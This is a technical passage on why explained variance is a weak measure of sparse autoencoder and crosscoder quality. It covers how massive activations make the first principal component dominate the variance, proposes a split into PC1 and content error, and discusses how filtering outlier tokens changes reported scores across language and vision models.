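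| Model and fine-tuning | Delta | k = 200 | k = 400 | Designated shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extreme sports advice | 80.46% | 79.29% | 81.64% | 80.07% |
| Llama, risky financial advice | 80.46% | 79.29% | 81.64% | 80.07% |
| Llama, bad medical advice | 80.07% | 79.29% | 81.64% | 80.07% |
| Qwen, extreme sports advice | 80.07% | 79.68% | 80.07% | 80.07% |
| Qwen, preference for cats | 76.17% | 79.29% | 80.07% | 80.07% |
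| Gemma, secret word | 76.17% | 74.21% | 79.29% | 75.39% |
| Llama, false baking facts | 72.65% | 69.53% | 77.73% | 72.65% |
| Llama, false referendum result | 72.26% | 69.53% | 77.73% | 73.04% |

Kassem and colleagues describe Delta-Crosscoder's scores as typically within 1–2 points of the baselines, but several gaps are larger, including 3.9 points for the preference for cats and 5.1 for the baking facts, both against k = 400. Small gaps may come only from rounding. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/256, cut off after two decimals. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. The code probably rounded the scores to this format, so a gap of 0.39 points is a single rounding step. In the earlier example, a perfect account of the fine-tuning would have raised the concatenated score by only two or three such steps.

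Explained variance also failed to predict which method found the fine-tuned behaviour. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They looked at the texts that activated each latent most strongly, and steered the model by adding or subtracting the latent's decoder direction while it generated text. By this test, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent for all ten organisms and the crosscoder with designated shared latents for six. The one with k = 400 had the highest or joint highest explained variance on every organism in the table, but succeeded on only four of the ten. (For k = 200, the paper gives four in one place and lists five in another.)

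The ten-out-of-ten result includes one weak case, the latent for the cat preference. Steering it had inconsistent effects on general prompts, and clearer effects only when the prompt asked about favourite animals. However, the method found no false differences in a control. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama, every non-shared latent had decoder directions of nearly equal length in both copies.

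It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the delta loss, which has a weight of 0.005. In the example with a change of variance 2, ignoring the change already adds 2 to the ordinary reconstruction error, and the delta loss would add only 0.01 if both terms are on the same scale. The reserved latents and the additional texts may therefore matter more, but the comparison with the baselines changes all three at once. The scores in the table don't settle the question either, because they measure how well the crosscoder reconstructs the activations rather than the difference between them.

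### Shared and exclusive latents

Explained variance is also weak evidence of whether a crosscoder has sorted its latents correctly into shared and model-specific ones. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model. Both had five layers and the same number of active parameters, and both were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories. An ordinary crosscoder on the third layer classed many latents as shared because their decoder vectors had similar lengths in the two models, but the vectors often pointed in unrelated directions, with cosine similarities close to zero.

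The researchers took this as a sign that the ordinary objective overestimates what the models share. They switched to designated shared latents combined with BatchTopK, which reached an explained variance of about 87% over 40,000 training steps. They do not state how this figure combines the two models. The crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. Among the latents classed as shared, only the designated ones had cosine similarities of about 1, as their tied decoders require. Some of the others still had opposite directions in the two models.

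A low cosine similarity is ambiguous here because the two models learned separately from random starting weights, so they may represent the same feature in different directions. Rotating all of one model's activations, and its decoder directions with them, would change the cosine similarities but not the explained variance. The latents could therefore represent the same features in different coordinates, or join unrelated features that happen to occur together, and either would be compatible with the 87%. Telling which is true requires other evidence, such as whether steering with the two directions has the same effect in both models.

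In a test of this kind, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using an ordinary crosscoder and their own design, the dedicated-feature crosscoder. This design reserves 5% of the latents for each model and fixes those latents' decoder directions for the other model at zero. Both crosscoders had 131,072 latents and an explained variance of 0.817. Their shares of dead latents were also similar, at 5.6% for the ordinary design and 5.0% for the dedicated-feature one.

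The latents specific to one model still differed between the two designs. In the ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average of 11% of their summed decoder length in Qwen. The researchers tested exclusivity independently by training a linear map between the two models' activations and using it to translate each latent's direction into the other model. They steered both models, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. More of the dedicated latents received the top exclusivity score, meaning their effects did not transfer. For latents classed as shared, the two designs gave nearly identical results.

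The dedicated design also found more differences that people would care about. It found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several in Qwen for Chinese government positions on topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. But most latents in the dedicated sets did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the narrower ones appeared in only two of three training runs.

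Artificial data with known features suggests why the score doesn't reflect this. Of 2,048 features, 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The dedicated design recovered more of these exclusive features than the ordinary one, but usually produced more false positives too. All the designs learned exclusive features later than shared ones, so explained variance may level off while a crosscoder is still learning the features that distinguish the models.

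### Agreement between training runs

Delisle and Tan tested whether crosscoders find the same latents when training starts from different random weights. They used four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B and trained three crosscoders with 8,192 latents for each pair and method. For every crosscoder, they ranked the latents by how much the reconstruction error rose without each one. They then counted how many of the top 50 had a match in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

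| Pair of activations | Ordinary | Separate scales | Random direction removed | PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 2.7% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 91.3% |
| One copy with PC1 doubled | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 83.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 93.0% |
| Training step 71,000 and final model | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 93.0% |

Only about 3–4% of the top latents recurred in the ordinary crosscoders. Removing PC1 from both inputs and adding it back to the reconstructions raised this to 83–93%. Agreement was just as low for two identical copies of a model, so differences between models did not cause it. Scaling each target separately did not help. It can stop one target from dominating the other, but it doesn't change the balance between directions within each target.

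Agreement across the whole dictionary was already much higher before PC1 was removed, at 60–73%, and removing PC1 changed it by at most about six percentage points. So the instability was concentrated in the latents that matter most for reconstruction, which a researcher would probably look at first.

Removing PC1 also improved the reconstruction of everything else. The content FVU, which leaves PC1 out of both the error and the variance, fell from 0.35–0.45 to 0.27–0.31. Adding variance along PC1 made the ordinary crosscoder worse at reconstructing the other directions. Its content FVU was 0.45 for the pair with PC1 doubled and 0.37 for the identical copies, although the two pairs have the same activations outside PC1.

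## One dominant direction can hide most of the error

PC1 causes the same problem in ordinary SAEs as in crosscoders. An SAE's explained variance can be close to 1 even when the SAE fails to explain a third of the variance outside PC1. Splitting the score into a part for PC1 and a part for everything else shows how large this error is.

### How massive activations produce PC1

A few outlier tokens can create a dominant direction only if their activations all differ from the rest in the same way. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace this shared difference in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early MLP blocks, which add extreme values to a few fixed dimensions, always in nearly the same proportions. The outlier tokens' activations vary before these blocks but point in almost the same direction afterwards, with cosine similarities close to 1 in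 Llama 2 7B. The identity of the token hardly matters, since more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the start of a text in all seven models tested. Mao and colleagues likewise find that the block adds a pattern already present in its weights.

To see what this does to the variance, suppose a share p of tokens lies at a distance c from the others along some direction. The mean then lies a distance pc from the ordinary tokens and (1 − p)c from the outliers, so the variance along this direction grows by

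p(1 − p)²c² + (1 − p)p²c² = p(1 − p)c²

If 1% of tokens are 100 units away from the rest, the separation between the two groups contributes a variance of 99. If the activations otherwise have a total variance of 1, the first principal component (PC1) lies almost exactly along the line between the groups and has 99% of the variance. The proportions in real models are similar. In Delisle and Tan's data, tokens with very large norms made up 1.4% of the sample for GPT-2, and PC1 had 96.9% of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 1.9% and 99.9%.

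Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* for a single text, without subtracting the mean. If the first token has a squared norm of M and the squared norms of the other tokens add up to R, some direction must account for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared norm, because the first token's own direction does. They also tested the cause by leaving out the first MLP block's contribution to the start token in LLaMA3 8B. That token's norm then stayed within twice the norm of other tokens, and the activations no longer collapsed onto a single direction.

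### Splitting the score in two

Write the error x − x̂ as the sum of e₁, the part along PC1, and e₂, the part in all other directions. The two parts are perpendicular, so

‖x − x̂‖² = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

Let V be the variance of the activations and w₁ the share of it along PC1. FVU_PC1 is the average of ‖e₁‖² divided by w₁V, and FVU_content is the average of ‖e₂‖² divided by (1 − w₁)V. Averaging the equation above over tokens and dividing by V gives

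FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly, the first term is zero and

FVU_content = FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

The usual FVU therefore understates the content FVU by a factor of 1/(1 − w₁). If w₁ = 0.99 and an SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance, the total FVU is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 and the reported explained variance is 99.7%. Halving the content error would raise it to 99.85%.

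Real SAEs also make some error along PC1. If that error is a share s of the total squared error, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU is (1 − s)/(1 − w₁). The simple factor, 1/(1 − w₁), is therefore an upper limit on this ratio, and total FVU understates content FVU whenever s is smaller than w₁. In Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs, s was below 0.3%, and the simple factor predicted the measured ratio to within 0.2%.

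### Results for language and vision models

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B. The training data were five million tokens of Wikipedia text for each model, in passages of at most 128 tokens. They measured total and content FVU on 200,000 test tokens for every model except the largest:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Content variance unexplained | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
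|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

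The Qwen SAE has the highest explained variance but also the largest unexplained share of content (content FVU). The Gemma-2-9B SAE has the lowest explained variance, yet its content FVU is about a third lower than Qwen's. Content FVU isn't a fair comparison between models either, because every SAE had 64 active latents regardless of the number of dimensions in the activation. Pythia-70M, which had the lowest content FVU, has only 512 dimensions, compared with 3,584 for Qwen.

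For Qwen, a method that recorded each activation's exact position along PC1 and used the mean for every other direction would score 99.89%. Reconstructing the content in those other directions can therefore raise the score by at most 0.11 percentage points.

The SAEs had still learned more than a few principal components. Delisle and Tan compared them with two PCA baselines that used 64 numbers per token outside PC1. The fixed baseline kept the next 64 principal components for every token and left 34–74% of the content variance unexplained. The adaptive baseline chose the 64 components with the largest squared values for each token and left 21–64% unexplained. The SAEs left 12–32% on the same data. For GPT-2, the fixed baseline left 54%, the adaptive baseline 36% and the SAE 14%. If all three methods reconstructed PC1 exactly, their ordinary explained variances for GPT-2 would look almost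 the same, at about 98.3%, 98.9% and 99.6%.

The same thing happens in DINOv2, a vision model that divides each image into patches and computes an activation for each. PC1 accounted for 96.2% of the variance at the layer tested. BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343, about 26 times larger. Delisle and Tan also redirected two neurons that produce large activations into a register, an extra token that doesn't represent any part of the image. PC1's share of the variance fell to 76%. SAEs trained on the altered activations would seem much worse judged by explained variance, which fell from 98.7% to 91.5%, but their content FVU hardly changed, at 0.349.

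A high score from another vision model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing PC1's share of the variance. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* takes its explained variance of 99.78% as a sign that the sparse code preserves most of the information in the activations. If PC1 had the same share there as in DINOv2, at most about 6% of the content variance would be missing, and the conclusion would be reasonable. If the share were like Qwen's, the content could be reconstructed worse than by predicting the mean, even with the same score.

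### Why separate runs rebuild PC1 from different latents

An SAE can reconstruct a position along PC1 with one latent whose direction matches PC1, or with several whose components outside PC1 cancel. Let PC1 be the direction (1, 0), and suppose the target is (60, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and value 60 reconstructs it exactly, and so do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 50. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there are endless such combinations. TopK limits how many latents are active but does not penalise their values, so this part of the loss is the same for each of these solutions, and runs with different random seeds reach different ones.

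Delisle and Tan found 38–106 latents of this kind in each model, about 1% of the live dictionary. At most 2.6% of them had a match in another run, at the same 0.7 threshold as in the crosscoder test. Penalising the sum of the latent values should favour the aligned solution, where the sum is 60 in the example instead of 100. On GPT-2, 94.9% of the 50 most important latents recurred with this penalty, compared with 6.4% without it. Explained variance was 99.52% in both cases.

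The latents that rebuild PC1 also tend to rank highest in importance, measured by how much the language model's loss rises when a researcher sets each latent to zero. Setting one of the two latents in the example to zero leaves (30, −40) or (30, 40). The reconstruction then has a false component of 40 units outside PC1, which the zeroed latent had been cancelling. To test whether this false component explains the rise in loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. The reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact, but in four models the loss still rose by 88–100% as much as when the whole latent was set to zero.

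In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, did not have this problem. When the researchers ranked latents by replacing active values with other typical active values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top latents recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking raises the recurrence rate to 77.5–96%. This requires no retraining and does not change the SAE's explained variance.

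### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to report content FVU next to the usual score. This requires an estimate of PC1, which Delisle and Tan computed from 50,000 activations, and a second pair of sums with that direction projected out. If a paper gives only explained variance, dividing its FVU by 1 − w₁ gives an upper limit on the content FVU. But w₁ has to be measured on the same tokens as the score, because leaving out the first position lowers it from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

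Removing exactly one direction is a convention, and it suits some layers better than others. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 has 92.4% of the variance and the second component only 0.7%, so there is a clear reason to remove only PC1. At layer 10, the figures are 45% and 8%, and it is less clear why the second component should stay.

The other remedies change the training. Delisle and Tan compared them on Qwen-2.5-7B, undoing each transformation before measuring the error:

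| Training method | Explained variance | Content variance unexplained | Language model's loss with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.96% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| PC1 removed and added back | 99.98% | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Each token normalised | 99.94% | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Whitened | 99.90% | 19.6% | 2.465 |

The PC1-removal method subtracts each activation's component along PC1, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the original component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the PC1 signal, but the SAE does not have to encode it. In the main experiment, content FVU fell by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% for the other eight models. The position along PC1 is an extra number to store, so the SAE in the table has 63 active latents instead of 64. It still keeps nearly all of the improvement for Qwen.

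The improvement comes from freeing latents for other uses. On tokens with very large norms, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, they used about 3 latents this way in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B but 27 in Qwen, which helps explain why Qwen gained so much more.

This approach requires retraining and adds a number for each token that no latent explains. It also makes explained variance even less informative, because the measure counts a component that the SAE was given. To test whether the latents became easier to describe, one language model described the top latents and another used the descriptions to predict when those latents would activate. Scores rose for GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models but fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

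Dividing every activation by its norm prevents a few tokens from dominating the variance. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs do this after subtracting each activation's mean coordinate. For one of these SAEs, content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original space but only 1.03 times in the normalised space. A score in the normalised space gives all tokens roughly equal weight, much like the per-token version of explained variance.

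Normalisation makes reconstructions of large activations less accurate. A relative error of 1% counts the same for every token during training, but once the norms are restored, it becomes an error of 0.1 for a token of norm 10 and 100 for a token of norm 10,000. This may be why content FVU rose from 32.3% to 47.4% for Qwen. For GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, normalisation changed content FVU by less than half a percentage point. The method also has to store each token's norm, and OpenAI's version has to store the average it subtracted as well.

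Whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all directions have about the same variance and PC1 no longer dominates the SAE's training loss. On Qwen, whitening lowered content FVU by 39.4%, slightly more than removing PC1 did, but raised total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value. Total FVU can rise while content FVU falls because the whitened SAE reconstructs PC1 less precisely. The split formula implies that about three quarters of its total error lies along PC1, although the SAE leaves less than 0.1% of PC1's variance unexplained.

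Someone choosing by explained variance would reject the whitened SAE for Qwen, even though it reconstructs the content much better and damages the model's predictions less. But Qwen is an extreme case. For GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening lowered content FVU by less than 2% and made the language model's loss a little worse. For Gemma-2-2B, it raised content FVU slightly.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with the SAEBench metrics. For TopK SAEs, explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794 and the score for preserving the model's predictions fell from 0.990 to 0.968, but the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent rose from 0.754 to 0.809. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may waste capacity on noisy directions because it gives every direction equal importance. Without separate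 scores for PC1 and content, we can't tell how much of the fall in explained variance came from noisier content rather than a less exact PC1.

Developers could also avoid the problem by training language models without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved text prediction. Other changes may not work. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their output, but the massive activations reappeared inside it. A new architecture also does not help someone who wants to interpret an existing model.

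### Published SAEs

The very large ratio for Qwen comes from SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained and scored on all tokens, without normalisation. Most published SAEs that they tested show a much smaller gap. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope (Google's SAEs for Gemma 2), Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was 1.49 for the Pythia SAEs and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3. For Qwen Scope, it was about 99 when the test included the extreme tokens that its developers had left out of training.

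A median can hide the layers where the problem is worst. In Gemma Scope, the ratio was 1.25 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. One SAE at layer 21 of the 9B model explained 81.9% of the total variance but only 71.8% of the content variance. In Gemma Scope 2, the ratio was 2.1–2.2 at layers 7 and 13 of Gemma 3 1B, and about 1.35 at layer 22.

All the Gemma Scope SAEs at a given layer had almost the same ratio, whatever their width or L0. The formula gives this result when error along PC1 is negligible, because w₁ depends only on the activations. Explained variance and content FVU then rank the SAEs on one layer in the same order. Dominance by PC1 therefore matters mainly for comparing layers or models and for judging how much is still missing. The rankings can disagree when some SAEs handle PC1 differently, as the whitened SAE does.

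### When PC1 should count

The language model still relies on PC1 when the score leaves it out. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's position along PC1 with the average position. The loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.00 to 3.19 in Gemma-2-2B. Doing the same to random directions raised the loss by at most 0.013 in any model.

The signal supports attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. Before each attention block, the model rescales every activation to a standard length. For an outlier token, this shrinks everything except the massive values, so all outlier tokens become nearly identical inputs. An attention head can learn to recognise this pattern and attend to these tokens when no other token is relevant.

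An SAE may also represent PC1 with stable, dedicated latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents in Gemma Scope that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many form pairs that point in opposite directions along a single line, and one class lies along the first principal components. When the researchers removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, very few frequent latents appeared. They conclude that such latents reflect real structure in the residual stream.

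The strongest reason to leave PC1 out is that it carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise properties such as the sentiment or topic of a passage from the full activations. Removing PC1 changed their average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of the eight models, while classifiers that used only PC1 did not do much better than guessing. In GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models, replacing the value along PC1 with its average at the same token position raised the loss by less than 0.005, so knowing the token's position is nearly enough. Sun and colleagues similarly found that massive activations can be replaced by constants. Using the positional average did more harm in the Pythia models, and in Qwen it raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so there the signal also depends on something other than position.

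Whether PC1 should count therefore depends on the purpose of the SAE. A researcher who puts reconstructions back into the language model needs PC1 to be reconstructed accurately, and can check this with FVU_PC1 or the model's loss. FVU_content is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of the text-dependent activity the latents describe. Reporting FVU_PC1, FVU_content and w₁ gives both readers the measure they need, and the ordinary score can be calculated from the three. The Qwen experiment also suggests that the reconstruction of PC1 does not have to be exact. The whitened SAE made a larger error along PC1 than the standard one, but the language model's loss was as low as when the exact component was added back.

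## Heavy-tailed norms and the choice of tokens

Massive activations concentrate variance on a few tokens as well as along one direction. Anyone computing explained variance therefore has to decide whether to include those tokens, and the choice can raise or lower the score by tens of percentage points.

### One token in a thousand

Suppose 999 tokens each have a squared distance of 1 from the mean activation and a squared error of 0.3. One outlier token has a squared distance of 9,000, which is 90% of the total. The score then depends on the SAE's error on that one token:

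| Outlier's squared error | Pooled explained variance | Per-token explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| 2,700 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 4,500 | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| (outlier left out) | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The pooled FVU is 0.9 times the outlier's ratio of error to squared distance, plus 0.1 times the other tokens' ratio of 0.3. The outlier therefore raises the score whenever its ratio is below 0.3, even if its error is large in absolute terms. With an error of 9, which is 30 times that of an ordinary token, the outlier still raises the score from 70% to 96.9%.

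Per-token averaging gives 70% in every row because the outlier counts as only one token in a thousand. This score describes the ordinary tokens well but doesn't show how well the outlier is reconstructed, even when the outlier's error is 4,500 and makes up 94% of all the squared error.

Outliers can also distort the per-token score by shifting the mean. If 1% of tokens lie 100 units away from the rest, the mean moves 1 unit towards them. An ordinary token whose squared distance from the centre of the ordinary tokens is 1 then has a squared distance of about 2 from the overall mean, so its ratio falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The per-token score rises to about 85%, although the SAE reconstructs no token any better.

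### Outliers in vision models

In vision transformers, where each image patch is a token, some patches have very large norms, often in plain background. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on twelve vision models and scored them both on all patches and on the outliers alone. They counted a patch as an outlier if its norm exceeded a threshold that they chose for each model, from 60 for the smallest CLIP model to 1,000 for the largest DeiT3 model. (CLIP and SigLIP2 learn from images with text, DINOv2 from images alone, and DeiT3 from labelled images.) Five of the twelve models show the pattern:

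| Model | FVU, all patches | FVU, outliers | L0, all patches | L0, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 29.3 | 14.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 29.4 | 7.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.215 | 0.101 | 32.3 | 10.2 |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 30.0 | 13.2 |

The outliers had the lower FVU in all twelve models, so they raise the pooled explained variance. Ro and colleagues do not say which mean they subtracted when they scored the outliers, but the conclusion holds either way, because the outliers are on average at least as far from the overall mean as from their own. Using the overall mean could only lower their FVU. The outliers also needed fewer latents than other patches, like the start marker in the language-model SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues.

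Cosine similarity roughly indicates how much error the pooled FVU misses because of the outliers. For DINOv2-B, the average cosine similarity between patches and their reconstructions was 0.911. At that value, the squared error is at least 17% of the activation's squared norm, yet the pooled FVU was only 3.9%. If the outliers supplied 90% of the variance, the FVU of the other patches would have to be about 38% to give a pooled FVU of 3.9%.

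The outliers in DINOv2-B had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their reconstructions, but this is weaker evidence of a good reconstruction than it seems. Suppose an outlier is the sum of a pattern of length 100 that all outliers share and an image-specific part of length 5 at right angles to it. An SAE that returned only the shared pattern would lose everything specific to the image and still have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

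Registers are extra tokens that can take over the large activations, leaving the patches without outliers. Delisle and Tan compared the standard DINOv2 with a version trained with registers. The largest patch norm was 57 times the median in the standard model and 1.7 times the median in the version with registers. SAEs explained 98.7% of the variance on the standard model but only 57% on the version with registers. Content FVU was also higher with registers, at 0.44 compared with 0.34, but total FVU changed much more, from 0.013 to 0.43.

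Researchers can also choose outliers by rank, but this always selects the same share of patches, whether or not any of them stand out. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on only the top 2.37% of patches by norm in DINOv2-small. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.63, far below the 0.999 for outliers in the larger DINOv2 models. The SAE designs differ, which may explain part of the gap. The top 2.37% in the small model may also be mostly ordinary patches, since Varma and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw these outliers emerge as DINOv2 models became larger.

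### Both effects in one language model

In Qwen3-8B, outliers lower the score at one layer and raise it at others. Delisle and Tan scored Qwen Scope SAEs on three layers of the base model, with and without the tokens whose norms were more than five times the median. About 0.8% of tokens were above this cut-off. The results for the SAEs with k = 50 were:

| Layer | Explained variance, all tokens | Explained variance, without outliers |
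|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2.1% | 76.0% |
| 18 | 77.5% | 67.1% |
| 30 | 92.6% | 71.6% |

Layer 7 has the lowest score with the outliers and the highest score without them. The SAEs were especially likely to reconstruct the outlier tokens poorly, because Qwen Scope's developers had left extreme activations out of the training data.

Almost all the error at layer 7 came from the outliers. Over all tokens, only 0.29% of the variance lies outside PC1. The ordinary tokens vary little along PC1, so they account for at most about 0.3% of the total variance. Their FVU is 0.24, so they contribute less than 0.1% of the squared error.

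By the same calculation, outliers account for at least 98% of the error at layer 18, yet including them raises explained variance by ten points. They hold about 99% of the variance there, and the SAE leaves a smaller share of their variance unexplained than it does for ordinary tokens. The outliers' share of the error therefore doesn't determine whether they raise or lower explained variance.

### Dropping the first token

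Massive activations often appear on the first token, so the simplest filter is to leave it out. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1's share of the variance after removing position zero, and again after also removing special tokens such as the start marker:

| Model | All tokens | Without position zero | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
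| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The filter works for GPT-2 and Llama, but in Pythia and Qwen enough outliers occur at later positions to keep PC1 dominant.

In the Gemma result, which used texts of up to 512 tokens, removing position zero did not change PC1's share, while removing special tokens lowered it from 71% to 12%. The start marker was evidently not at position zero, perhaps because padding came before it. It is safer to look for the marker than to rely on its position.

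Running the model without a start marker is a different intervention, because the model may then produce outliers on other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share was 98% without the marker and still 91% after also removing position zero. In Gemma-2-2B, running without the marker lowered the share to 9%.

The length of the texts also affects how many first tokens enter the score. Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths:

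| Tokens per text | Explained variance | Content variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 512 | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 2,049 | 88.1% | 82.2% |

The ordinary score falls by almost ten points as the texts get longer, even though the SAE explains slightly more of the content. First tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer texts, so PC1's share of the variance drops from 88% to 33%. Two papers can therefore report very different scores for the same SAE just because one used shorter texts.

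### Cut-offs based on the median norm

Excluding tokens whose norm exceeds a set multiple of the median removes outliers at any position. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median for Qwen Scope because its developers had not published theirs. At layers 7 and 18, all three cut-offs removed the same 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio of content FVU to total FVU from 92–220 to about 1.03.

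The choice of cut-off mattered at layer 30. Cut-offs of 5 and 10 still removed 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio from 4.0 to about 1.09, but a cut-off of 20 removed almost no tokens and left the ratio at 4.0. Trying several cut-offs is therefore a useful check. If they all give the same score, there is probably a clear gap between the outliers and the other tokens. Papers also need to state whether the cut-off applies to norms or squared norms, because 20 times the median squared norm corresponds to only about 4.5 times the median norm.

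Filtering the training data is a separate decision from filtering the test data. Delisle and Tan trained some SAEs on all tokens and others without tokens above ten times the median norm, then scored both kinds on all tokens and on those below the cut-off:

| Model | Trained on all, scored on all | Trained on filtered, scored on all | Trained on all, scored below cut-off | Trained on filtered, scored below cut-off |
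|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | −253% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 92.0% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.6% | −544% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 68.5% | 98.6% | 98.3% |

Leaving outliers out of training hardly improved the SAEs' results on ordinary tokens. The score rose by less than 0.3 points in three models and fell slightly in Qwen. But these SAEs reconstructed the outlier tokens very poorly, and putting the SAEs' reconstructions into GPT-2 raised its loss from 4.11 to 5.32. Anyone using such an SAE inside the model should keep the original activations for outlier tokens.

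### Recomputing the mean

The Qwen SAEs explained 98.6% of the variance on tokens below the cut-off, which is surprisingly high given that they explained only 72% of the content variance on those tokens. This is probably because Delisle and Tan define variance around the mean of the training activations, which outliers had pulled away from the ordinary tokens. The ordinary tokens are therefore all displaced from the mean in the same direction, and this shared displacement counts as variance, even though an SAE can reproduce it with a constant vector.

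The size of the effect is predictable. As shown earlier, a share p of tokens at a distance c from the rest adds p(1 − p)c² to the variance and moves the mean a distance pc away from the ordinary tokens. The squared displacement is therefore p/(1 − p) times the added variance. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens were outliers and PC1 held 96.9% of the variance, so the squared displacement is about 0.014 × 96.9%, or 1.4% of the total variance, while the content variance is 3.1%. The displacement should therefore inflate the denominator for ordinary tokens by a factor of (1.4 + 3.1)/3.1, or about 1.4. The published content and total FVUs for these tokens are 0.136 and 0.094, a ratio of 1.44. For Qwen, the same calculation gives a predicted ratio of about 18, and the published ratio is 21.

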